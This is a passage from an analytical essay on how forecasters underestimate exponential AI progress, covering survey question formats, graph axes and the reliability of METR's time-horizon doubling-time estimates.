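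About half of the error came from the starting level. The $4.7 billion figure included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, but by December the three companies' combined revenue was running at about $6.4 billion a year. If the median respondent had applied the same growth factor, 3.4, to the later figure, the forecast would have been $21.8 billion. The rest of the error, about half a doubling, came from the growth factor, because revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025.

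An outdated starting level may also have contributed to the low Cybench forecast. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Epoch AI mentions other reasons: some respondents did not extrapolate the benchmark's past trend, and many thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a test of hacking skills.

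Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. According to Binksmith and colleagues, that score exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts, and the median for the whole group ended up almost exactly right. Extrapolating more accurately from the published scores would not have helped the earlier respondents, because those scores gave no sign of a twelvefold jump within weeks.

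The survey's respondents also made some large overestimates. Their median forecast for public concern about technology was 1.7 doublings too high, although they may have just picked a small round number. They expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach the maximum, and their forecast was seven percentage points too high. Cotra, who finished third among the respondents, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue.

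### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasts of AI progress that are too high are fairly common, even among people who follow AI closely. They would be rare if experts consistently projected progress in straight lines.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt cut the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress was plausible and that the time horizon might reach 8 hours by that summer. OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. The time horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, faster than every 185 days in 2024 but slower than very fast progress would have required.

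Greenblatt also predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the following two years, partly because the speed-up of 2025 might have been a one-time effect of o3. This turned out to be too slow, since at that pace the time horizon would have been about 16 hours in November 2026, less than half a working week. Greenblatt had already revised the forecast earlier in 2026, when Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. Greenblatt therefore overestimated progress at first and later underestimated it, despite reasoning in doubling times throughout.

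The AI Futures Project had a similar experience with *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. It also reports that AI coding had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months.

Surveys about milestones have also produced errors in both directions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the predictions of 352 AI researchers who had estimated in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Of the twelve dates that could be judged wrong when Alexander wrote, six were too early and six too late. A new group answered the same questions in 2022 and did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later, and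 some had already happened when they answered.

Alexander suggests that researchers may choose a distance into the future that sounds suitable for a hard problem, whatever the current year is. This explanation does not involve compounding. Between the two surveys, the median predicted date moved back by three years, although six years had passed. If researchers say "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and the milestone arrives in 2023, the first forecast is about one year too early and the second about five years too late, even though both groups used the same method.

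Forecasts can also be too high because the measured trend does not carry over to the work that people care about. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's time horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, or more than five doublings. Part of this gap arises because the internal data cover messier tasks than METR's. An expert asked about "AI progress" in general could reasonably be thinking of the slower progress on messier tasks, and their answer would then look too low against METR's trend.

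### Low forecasts without any compounding error

Forecasters who compound correctly can still make errors as large as some of those in the laboratory if growth speeds up. A forecaster who assumed at the beginning of 2024 that time horizons would double every 212 days would have correctly calculated an 11-fold increase over two years. At METR's doubling time of 118 days for the period since 2024, the increase was about 73-fold, so the forecast would have been 2.7 doublings too low.

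Few people foresaw that speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability at about the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Forecasters who relied on the earlier trend were wrong because they understandably didn't expect it to change, rather than because they miscalculated.

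Someone who foresaw the faster pace but neglected compounding could have given a similarly low forecast. A doubling every 118 days is growth of about 750% a year, and adding 750% of the starting value each year gives a 16-fold increase over two years. An expert who expected a brief burst of fast progress followed by a slowdown could have reached the same figure, as could one who expected a doubling every six months. By the end of 2025, all three forecasts would have looked equally low.

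A forecaster's stated reasoning is better evidence of whether a forecast reflects exponential growth bias than the size of its error. Cotra, Greenblatt, the revenue forecasters and some of the XPT teams explained enough of their reasoning to show that they were thinking in growth factors or doubling times. But they may not be typical, because people who answer by intuition are the most likely to project a straight line and seldom record their reasoning.

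## Choosing between a level, a growth rate, a doubling time and a date

Survey organisers can choose a question that makes experts rely less on intuition. They can ask about the same expected growth as a level, a growth rate, a doubling time or a date. The table gives a sample question of each kind, with the answers of an expert who believes the current time horizon of 5 hours will double every 4 months.

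| Answer asked for | Sample question | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Level | What will the longest 50% time horizon of any AI system be in 12 months? | 40 hours |
| Growth rate | By what percentage will it grow each month, on average, over the next 12 months? | 19% |
| Doubling time | How many months will it take to double, on average, over the next 12 months? | 4 months |
| Date | In how many months will it first reach 40 hours? | 12 months |

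All four questions would give the organisers the same information if experts always calculated carefully, but some require more calculation than others. To give a level or a date, an expert has to settle on a growth rate and then either compound it or count the doublings between 5 hours and 40 hours. An expert who gives a growth rate or a doubling time can leave the compounding to the organisers. This makes a low forecast easier to interpret, because a doubling time of 7 months describes the expected rate directly, while a level of 16 hours could reflect either a low expected rate or a mistake in compounding.

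Asking for a growth rate can lead to a different mistake. An expert who expects the time horizon to rise from 5 hours to 40 in a year expects growth of 700%. If the expert divides 700% by 12 and answers 58% a month, organisers who compound that rate will get a time horizon of about 1,240 hours. Here, neglecting compounding makes the forecast far too high. The mistake is less likely with doubling times, because it is easy to count the doublings from 5 to 10, 20 and 40.

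### Four versions of one question

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports the full experiment, only half of which appeared in the 2021 article on the imaginary Swiss epidemic. On 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools, universities and non-essential shops, 459 students answered questions online. The experiment excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

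The epidemic again started from 974 cases. Students were told either that it grew by 26% a day or that it doubled every 3 days, and were asked either how many people would be infected in 30 days or how long it would take until 1 million were infected. This made four groups of 111 to 116 students. Every student also answered the same question about a slower epidemic, which grew by 9% a day or doubled every 8 days. The researchers asked them not to use calculators and paid everyone the same 10 francs, so nobody could earn more by cheating. The answer box had no units, because units might have hinted at the size of the answer.

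| Growth stated as | Answer asked for | Fast growth: median (correct) | Underestimated fast growth | Slow growth: median (correct) | Underestimated slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rate | Cases | 15,000 (999,253) | 90% | 5,000 (12,923) | 65% |
| Doubling time | Cases | 256,000 (997,376) | 67% | 15,000 (13,105) | 41% |
| Daily rate | Time | 30 days (30) | 42% | 90 days (80) | 54% |
| Doubling time | Time | 30 days (30) | 21% | 80 days (80) | 28% |

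Students who had to give a time underestimated growth if their answer was too long.

When fast growth was stated as a daily rate, the median estimate of cases was six doublings too low, not far above the 8,600 or so that a straight-line projection gives. Stating the same growth as a doubling time reduced the error to two doublings.

Asking for a time made an even bigger difference. The median student who read the daily rate and had to give a time correctly answered 30 days, although linear growth would have taken almost 11 years to reach 1 million cases. The median answer from students who had to give a number of cases was 15,000, which implies a doubling time of 7.6 days. At that pace, the country would need 76 days to reach 1 million. Because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, the gap between 76 days and 30 must come from the question.

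Some of the students who gave a time had probably worked it out by multiplying ten doublings by 3 days to get 30 days. In the group that read the doubling time, the median was 30 days and only 21% gave a longer time, so at least 29% answered exactly 30. Few people can do the equivalent calculation with 26% a day in their heads. Someone with no idea might naturally guess "about a month", but the median for the slower epidemic was 90 days, so the students weren't just guessing a month whatever the growth rate. The shares in the table also make the students who gave a time look more accurate than they were, because someone who answered 5 days counts as free of the bias despite being badly wrong.

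The slower epidemic is closer to a typical question about AI because its cases double 3.75 times in 30 days, similar to the three doublings in a year in the running example. The students' median estimate was 1.4 doublings too low when they were given the daily growth rate and 0.2 doublings too high when they were given the doubling time. In every comparison, the share of students who underestimated growth was 21 to 26 percentage points lower with the doubling time.

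Asking for a time helped much less when growth was slow, by 11 to 13 points instead of 46 to 48. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of asking for a time, because students had to think through ten doublings to reach 1 million cases but fewer than four to reach day 30.

The researchers tested the students' awareness of the bias by asking how other participants had probably answered the question about fast growth. Among students who gave a number of cases, 83% of those who had read the daily rate and 91% of those who had read the doubling time thought that most others had answered too low. Among students who gave a time, 66% thought that most others had given too long a time, but only 21% of those who had read the doubling time had done so.

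### When experts have to supply the rate

The researchers gave participants the growth rate, but nobody can supply the future growth rate of AI. The experiment therefore supports stating a past trend as a doubling time when experts have to project it, and asking them for the date at which a quantity will reach a threshold. It provides no evidence that experts will estimate a doubling time more accurately than a monthly percentage. The advantage of these formats is also likely to be smaller among people who know how to compound and can use a calculator.

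Organisers who have only a percentage growth rate can convert it to a doubling time. Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, dividing 72 by the growth rate in percent. For 19% a month this gives 3.8 months, close to the correct 4. The rule fails for very fast growth, which needs the exact formula. For 700% a year the rule gives a tenth of a year, or a little over one month, when the correct doubling time is 4 months.

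A date question works best if the threshold is a level of a measured quantity and the expert knows the present level. This was true for the Swiss students, but not for researchers who estimate when AI will write a bestselling novel. They may just pick a number of years that sounds right, as Alexander suggested. An expert could also guess this way when the threshold is 160 hours, but the organisers can then calculate the implied doubling time and ask whether the expert believes it.

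### Asking for returns instead of prices

Financial forecasters have to estimate the growth rate themselves. A share's price is a level and its return is the percentage change in that price, so researchers can ask for either and compare the forecasts.

Glaser, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts*, showed seven stock market series to about 250 students at two German universities. Half forecast prices and the other half returns. Asking for a rate instead of a price made students extrapolate the trend more strongly. Those who forecast returns expected higher returns than the price group for rising series and lower returns for falling ones. Both groups were overconfident and underestimated how much returns vary, but the students who forecast returns underestimated it more.

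A later set of experiments found a more uniform effect. In two studies, Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2016), in *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets*, asked students to forecast artificial assets one month ahead. Half of the assets tended to rise and half to fall. Students who forecast returns gave higher forecasts than those who forecast prices, by 2.4 percentage points a month in one study and 1.9 in the other. In a third study, 212 finance professionals, with an average of 23 years in the industry, forecast the German share index. Asking them for a return instead of an index level raised their forecasts by 1.1 percentage points a month. The final article, published in 2019, reached the same main conclusions.

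In both research projects, people gave higher answers for rising series when asked for a rate. This finding is relevant to AI measures such as the time horizon, which have been rising. The projects' results differed for falling series, since in the later project the effect didn't depend significantly on the past trend.

The higher answers had little to do with compounding, because a forecast one month ahead doesn't require any. Among the students, the effect was weaker for those who did well on a test of whether people question their first answer, while skill with numbers made no significant difference. So if the organisers of an AI survey switch from asking for levels to asking for growth rates and the forecasts rise, they can't conclude that they have removed exponential growth bias, because some of the increase may come from how people respond to percentages.

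The size of this effect for AI is uncertain. Adding 1.1 points to a growth rate of 19% a month raises the one-year forecast from 40 hours to about 45, or a sixth of a doubling. But 1.1 points was a large shift for the finance professionals, because the index rose by an average of only 1.5% a month during the study. The shift could be larger than 1.1 points for a quantity that grows by 19% a month.

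### Growth rates in economic surveys

Economists who study climate change need forecasts of output per person a century or more ahead. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) asked for these forecasts as growth rates. Experts saw a graph of growth from 1900 to 2000 and gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for average yearly growth in output per person up to 2100. This was an early stage of the survey that Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus published in 2018.

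The central estimates of the first 11 experts ranged from 0.6% to 4.3% growth a year. Over the 90 years from 2010 to 2100, growth of 0.6% a year makes people 1.7 times as rich, while growth of 4.3% makes them 44 times as rich. These outcomes are 4.7 doublings apart, but someone who fills in percentages might not notice, because the difference between the two rates may look moderate.

*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey that asked ten economists for levels rather than growth rates, at dates as far off as 2300. Because many economists think in growth rates, the organisers supplied a spreadsheet that turned an average growth rate into the resulting level, and encouraged the experts to look at the levels as they changed the rates. Each expert also had to describe a future that could plausibly lead to their numbers.

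This arrangement suits long forecasts because the expert judges the rate, the spreadsheet compounds it, and the expert can reconsider if the result looks wrong. Growth of 5% a year sounds unremarkable, but Rennert and colleagues point out that it would raise the average income above $10 billion if it lasted until 2300. Even with the spreadsheet, the experts' combined forecast gave a 1% chance to growth of at least 4.4% a year until 2300, which would multiply output per person about 170,000 times.

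Neither survey tested its format against another, so nobody knows which way the format shifted the economists' answers. The surveys are useful as examples of good practice, but not as evidence about bias.

### Graphs and tables

Experts usually see past data before they answer, and how organisers display it can also influence the forecast. Exponential growth curves upward on a linear axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts. It becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

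Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots. Their projections of linear trends were precise and almost unbiased, but they underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, whether they answered by pointing or with a number. Using a logarithmic axis or replacing the scattered points with a smooth curve reduced the error. Like Jones, the researchers think the error arises because people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve. Measurements of AI progress are noisy, so organisers should probably draw the fitted trend as well as the individual models.

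The range of the axis matters too. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* showed participants the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. At the two slowest of the five growth rates, their estimates were better with a logarithmic axis than with a linear one. At the faster rates, their estimates were worst with a linear axis that ran to 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, which made the early growth look almost flat. An AI survey would create the same problem if it plotted the past year's time horizons on a linear axis that ran to 320 hours.

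Values are harder to read off a logarithmic axis, however. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed Lithuanian students of foreign languages or computer science a graph of imaginary coronavirus cases in three countries. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% were right with a logarithmic axis and 60% with a linear one. But when asked to read off the number of cases on a given day, 42% were right with the logarithmic axis and 86% with the linear one. Many took a point halfway between the lines for 100 and 1,000 to mean about 500, when it meant about 300. On a graph of time horizons, a point halfway between 10 and 100 hours means about 32 hours, so someone who reads it as 55 is 0.8 doublings too high.

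When the same students had to predict a number a few days ahead, they underestimated it with a linear axis and overestimated it with a logarithmic one. According to Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, two earlier studies also found overestimates with logarithmic axes, and in another, even professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes were linear. A logarithmic graph may therefore replace an underestimate with an overestimate.

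Computer science students are the closest of these groups to AI researchers, and at first they did no better than the language students. After two slides of explanation, the share who read the logarithmic graph correctly rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students. Each combination of subject and axis had only about 24 students, and the second graph had more labels and gridlines, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, an organiser can easily add a two-slide explanation and a few more labels.

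A list of numbers may be better than a graph for judging exponential growth. In March 2020, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar showed people in 43 countries three weekly totals of real coronavirus cases, without naming the country, and asked them to predict the totals one and two weeks later (*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, 2020). For the early phase of the outbreaks, the median prediction two weeks ahead was 1,081, while the actual average was 9,189, a difference of about three doublings. As in the 1975 experiments, people who saw the totals as numbers underestimated less than people who saw them on a graph.

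Organisers could also plot past growth rates instead of levels, but in finance this lowered forecasts. In two experiments that Glaser and colleagues ran in 2015, students expected monthly returns 1.7 and 1.0 percentage points lower when they saw a bar chart of past returns instead of a line chart of prices. Students who saw price charts extrapolated only from the latest movements, while those who both saw and forecast returns took the whole year into account. If AI experts react similarly, they will rely more on the latest models when they see a graph of levels and more on the longer trend when they see a graph of growth rates.

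### The reciprocal scale of doubling times

A drawback of doubling times, which percentages don't share, is that a one-month difference means little when growth is slow and a lot when it is fast. This is because the number of doublings in a year is 12 divided by the doubling time in months.

| Change in doubling time | Doublings per year | 5 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 to 11 months | From 1 to 1.09 | 10.7 hours instead of 10 |
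| From 8 to 7 months | From 1.5 to 1.71 | 16.4 hours instead of 14.1 |
| From 4 to 3 months | From 3 to 4 | 80 hours instead of 40 |

Fuel economy in miles per gallon has the same fault. Going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves twice as much fuel over a given distance as going from 20 to 40.

An expert who thinks in doubling times can easily give a lopsided forecast range without noticing. For example, if the starting value is 5 hours, a doubling time of four months, give or take one, implies a value between 26 and 80 hours after a year. The upper end is a full doubling above the central forecast of 40 hours, while the lower end is only 0.6 doublings below it. For the same reason, averaging several experts' doubling times can be misleading.

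A shorter doubling time also means faster growth, which can confuse experts who are asked for percentiles. An expert asked for the 10th percentile may give a long doubling time, thinking of slow AI progress, when the organisers wanted a short one, or the reverse. An expert who expects no progress can't give a number, because a quantity that doesn't grow never doubles.

Asking for the number of doublings in the next year would solve these problems. A given difference between two answers would mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, and zero would be a valid answer. But none of these experiments tested that wording, and fractions of a doubling are not intuitive. Few people know offhand that two and a half doublings multiply a quantity by 5.7. The number of doublings is probably more useful for giving feedback and analysing answers than for asking the question.

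### A recommended wording

For the running example, an organiser could ask:

> The longest 50% time horizon of any AI system is now 5 hours. A year ago it was about 38 minutes, so it has doubled about every 4 months.
>
> 1. In how many months do you expect it to reach 20 hours? You may answer "never".
>
> 2. Think of the level you expect in 12 months. If the time horizon grew at a steady pace from now until then, how many months would each doubling take? Give your best guess, a low number that you think the doubling time has only a 10% chance of falling below, and a high number that you think it has only a 10% chance of exceeding. If you expect no growth, write "no growth".
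>
> After you answer question 2, the form will show how many times the time horizon would double in a year and the level it would reach. You can then change your answers to question 2.

The introduction states the past trend as a doubling time because the Swiss students projected growth much better from doubling times than from percentages. It also gives both levels, so that an expert who misremembers last year's time horizon doesn't start from the wrong trend. The organisers should place beside it a table of past values, a logarithmic graph with plenty of labelled lines, and a short explanation of how to read the axis.

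The date question comes before the doubling-time question so that experts can't copy the date from the levels the form shows them later. The 20-hour threshold is only two doublings away, which most experts can work out without a calculator.

The second question asks for a doubling time instead of a level so that the organisers can do the compounding. "A steady pace" gives the average an exact meaning even if the expert expects growth to speed up or slow down during the year. Asking for a faster and a slower pace avoids confusion about which end of the range is which. The feedback serves the same purpose as the economists' spreadsheet and is especially important for the range. An expert who sees that "3 to 5 months" means 26 to 80 hours may decide that the range is too wide or too lopsided. Organisers should keep both the original and the revised answers, because the originals show what the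 expert believed before seeing any levels.

No one has tested this wording on AI researchers. A survey with enough participants could ask a randomly chosen half for the level in 12 months and the other half for the doubling time. If the forecast levels were lower than those calculated from the doubling times, the gap could come from a failure to compound or from the tendency, seen among finance professionals, to give higher forecasts when asked for a rate.

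## Using task-horizon doubling times as an anchor

An anchor is a measured past trend that organisers show to experts as a starting point for judgment. The wording recommended above uses, as an example, a time horizon that has doubled about every 4 months. Published estimates of the doubling time range from about 3 to 7 months, and nearly all come from METR. They differ mainly in which models and tasks METR included, so the organisers' choice of anchor can influence the experts' forecasts.

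### From human task times to a doubling time

METR begins by timing people on a set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that skilled professionals typically made about four attempts at each task. METR took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2 hours, not 2.5. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

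An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, α reflects the system's overall ability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% success the left side is 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

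With t in hours, a system with α = 1.39 and β = 0.6 has a 50% time horizon of 5 hours and an 80% time horizon of 1 hour, and it succeeds at a fifth of 25-hour tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also reported a roughly fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's first paper on the method.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks at its 50% time horizon. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range around GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

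To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the logarithm is to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in days.

A trend line is necessary because the doubling time between two models depends on which two are compared. Under METR's Time Horizon 1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, about 6.5 doublings above either. The doubling time is 151 days if measured from the March version and 116 days if measured from the November version. METR's trend line through the leading models since 2023 gives 131 days.

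METR doesn't use release dates to calculate time horizons, so this procedure doesn't force the growth to be exponential. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which accelerates faster than an exponential, and both fitted much worse. It rejected an S-shaped trend because growth had shown no sign of slowing, so there was no way to tell from the data where the curve would level off. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) presents four curves that fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The doubling time therefore describes past growth well, but experts still have to judge whether that growth will last.

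### How much the window matters

METR's estimates have become shorter with almost every update.

| Published | Models and tasks | Doubling time | 5 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019, first task set | about 7 months | 16 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2023, first task set | 165 days | 23 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 34 hours |
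| January 2026 | Since 2024, first task set | 109 days | 51 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 86 hours |
| November 2026 | New set with longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 50 hours |

The doubling time in the last row is the one Faisal reported for METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

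The highest and lowest one-year projections in the table are 2.4 doublings apart, while a correct answer of 40 hours and a straight-line answer of 20 are only one doubling apart. Equally careful experts could therefore give very different forecasts if one organiser showed them only the 7-month trend and another showed them only the 89-day trend, even though neither organiser would have shown anything false.

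Shorter windows give faster growth because progress sped up around 2024, but they also contain fewer models. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, notes that METR's original report mentioned a possible doubling time of 3 to 5 months, based on only six data points. Estimates vary even for the same window. Cotra used a doubling time of 118 days for the period since 2024, which would take a 5-hour time horizon to about 43 hours after a year. Other published figures for that period give as much as 86 hours.

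The doubling time also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Between the first task set and Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The time-horizon estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the estimates for earlier models and raising them for later ones made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

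METR describes the change as 20% faster progress because the doubling time fell by about 20%, from 165 to 131 days. But the number of doublings per year rose from 2.2 to 2.8, which is 26% faster. The percentages differ because doubling time is the reciprocal of doublings per year. This is a reason to compare trends in doublings per year, even when forecasters are asked for a doubling time.

Each estimate also has a margin of error. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. After a year, the projected task horizon would be 53 hours at the fast end of that range and 24 hours at the slow end.

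### Why the growth rate is firmer than the level

Some errors that badly distort the time horizon leave the doubling time unchanged. If METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are all twice what they should be, every model's time horizon is also twice what it should be. The ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same, and so does the number of doublings between them.

ErnestScribbler tested this in the November 2026 reanalysis by changing how METR's human times enter the calculation. METR treats the average successful time for each task as exact, ignoring failed attempts, the uncertainty from having only a few attempts, and the weakness of the estimates for tasks that nobody completed. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for the time horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic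 error as large as the typical difference between people produces the factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier. Each of these changes moved the doubling time by less than 10%.

For the running example, a factor of 2.3 means the true starting level could be anywhere from 2.2 to 11.5 hours, or 1.2 doublings either way. At one doubling every 4 months, that would bring forward or delay the date of any threshold by almost 5 months. An error of 10% in the doubling time would change the one-year projection from 40 hours to between 33 and 50, or about 0.3 doublings either way. The rate error grows with each year of the forecast while the level error stays the same, so the rate error becomes larger only after about four years.

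Most of the uncertainty about the level disappears if the survey asks experts to forecast METR's own measurements. Suppose the human times are too long by a factor of 2.3, both today and in a year. The expert then starts from an inflated 5 hours, and the organisers score the forecast against a result inflated by the same factor. The error still matters when someone wants to know what an AI system can really do in a week.

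The doubling time was found to be robust only to errors in the human completion times. Changing the task set shortened the doubling time by a fifth, and changing the window had a larger effect. Even errors in the human times can affect the rate if they are larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who finish faster. The public data can't show whether it did.

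If so, METR would be underestimating how long the hardest tasks take a typical professional. In the running example, the time horizon rose from 38 minutes to 5 hours in a year. If the tasks that METR counts as 5-hour ones would take a typical professional 7.5 hours, the horizon doubled 3.6 times instead of 3, and the doubling time was 3.3 months instead of 4.

The measurements are weakest for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take people at least 8 hours. It warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set. In a research note from March, METR explained that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Cutting the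 latest model's time horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling from the growth since 2023 and makes the doubling time roughly 5% longer.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps in difficulty

An increase in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance on METR's graph as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian found that the first increase is much easier for an AI system. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of the time a human needs, but Nguyen and Fithian let it follow a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which means that longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for an AI system than shorter ones. A small improvement can therefore produce several doublings of the time horizon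 there.

The flexible curve predicted success better than METR's approach on all 12 measures, which were calculated on groups of tasks held back from the fitting. The difference came mainly from systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the most capable systems, the two approaches gave almost the same results.

Despite this finding, METR's graph appears to be a good record of how quickly ability has grown since GPT-4, even though about three of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 took place below 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly. The graph is less reliable as a measure of how long a task each of the earlier systems could complete. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential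 trend.

METR had accepted part of this criticism in a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, where it wrote that a more flexible curve would be better but that it had wanted a method that was easy to understand. METR later tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each AI system and got no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think that sharing one curve among all the systems made the difference. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argues that many different success curves lead to the same exponential trend.

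Forecasting is difficult beyond the longest tasks in the data, which take about 30 hours. Nobody knows whether a 160-hour task is much harder for an AI system than a 40-hour one. If it is only a little harder, the time horizon could go from 40 to 160 hours very quickly, even if ability improves no faster than before. If it is far harder, the same two doublings could take years. An expert who gives a long doubling time may believe that longer tasks are far harder, and may not expect AI research to slow down at all.

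### Messier work and slower growth

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, so they suit the trial-and-error training described earlier. Such training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. The November 2026 update therefore included tasks that depend on judgment. AI systems had to design new tests of AI ability in one task and score philosophical arguments in another. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the systems scored arguments worse than people did.

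METR has never presented the time horizon as a measure of all work. It explains that a 2-hour task is one a new employee or freelancer could finish in 2 hours, and that someone who already knows the project would often be faster. Its earlier research found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

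A critical article in Transformer questions whether the other fields are independent evidence. Many of the human times in those comparisons are guesses, the tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and AI companies train their systems for all of them, so the trends could look alike because the comparisons share the same faults.

For some kinds of work, the time a task takes people may not be a useful measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR research on understanding videos, where human time was a poor guide to whether an AI system would succeed. They cite a similar result by Mertens and colleagues for a wide range of jobs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and warns against treating the resulting time horizons as universal constants, since they depend on the human comparison group, the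 type of task and the attempts available for each model.

Naam argues that METR's trend is misleading even about AI research, the work it is supposed to help us understand. Naam projected that METR's 80% time horizon for the best AI systems would be 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026. That is 133 times the time horizon for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap arises because the projection is for the best systems available anywhere. When the same models are compared, the factors are 33 and 41.

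Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. This would have a large effect at a success rate of 80%. Suppose that nobody can do 15% of the tasks given to the AI system in the running example. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the system would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On the logistic curve described above, its 80% time horizon would fall from 1 hour to 12 minutes. That is a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings, while the gap is a factor of 33, or five doublings. Impossible tasks could thus explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

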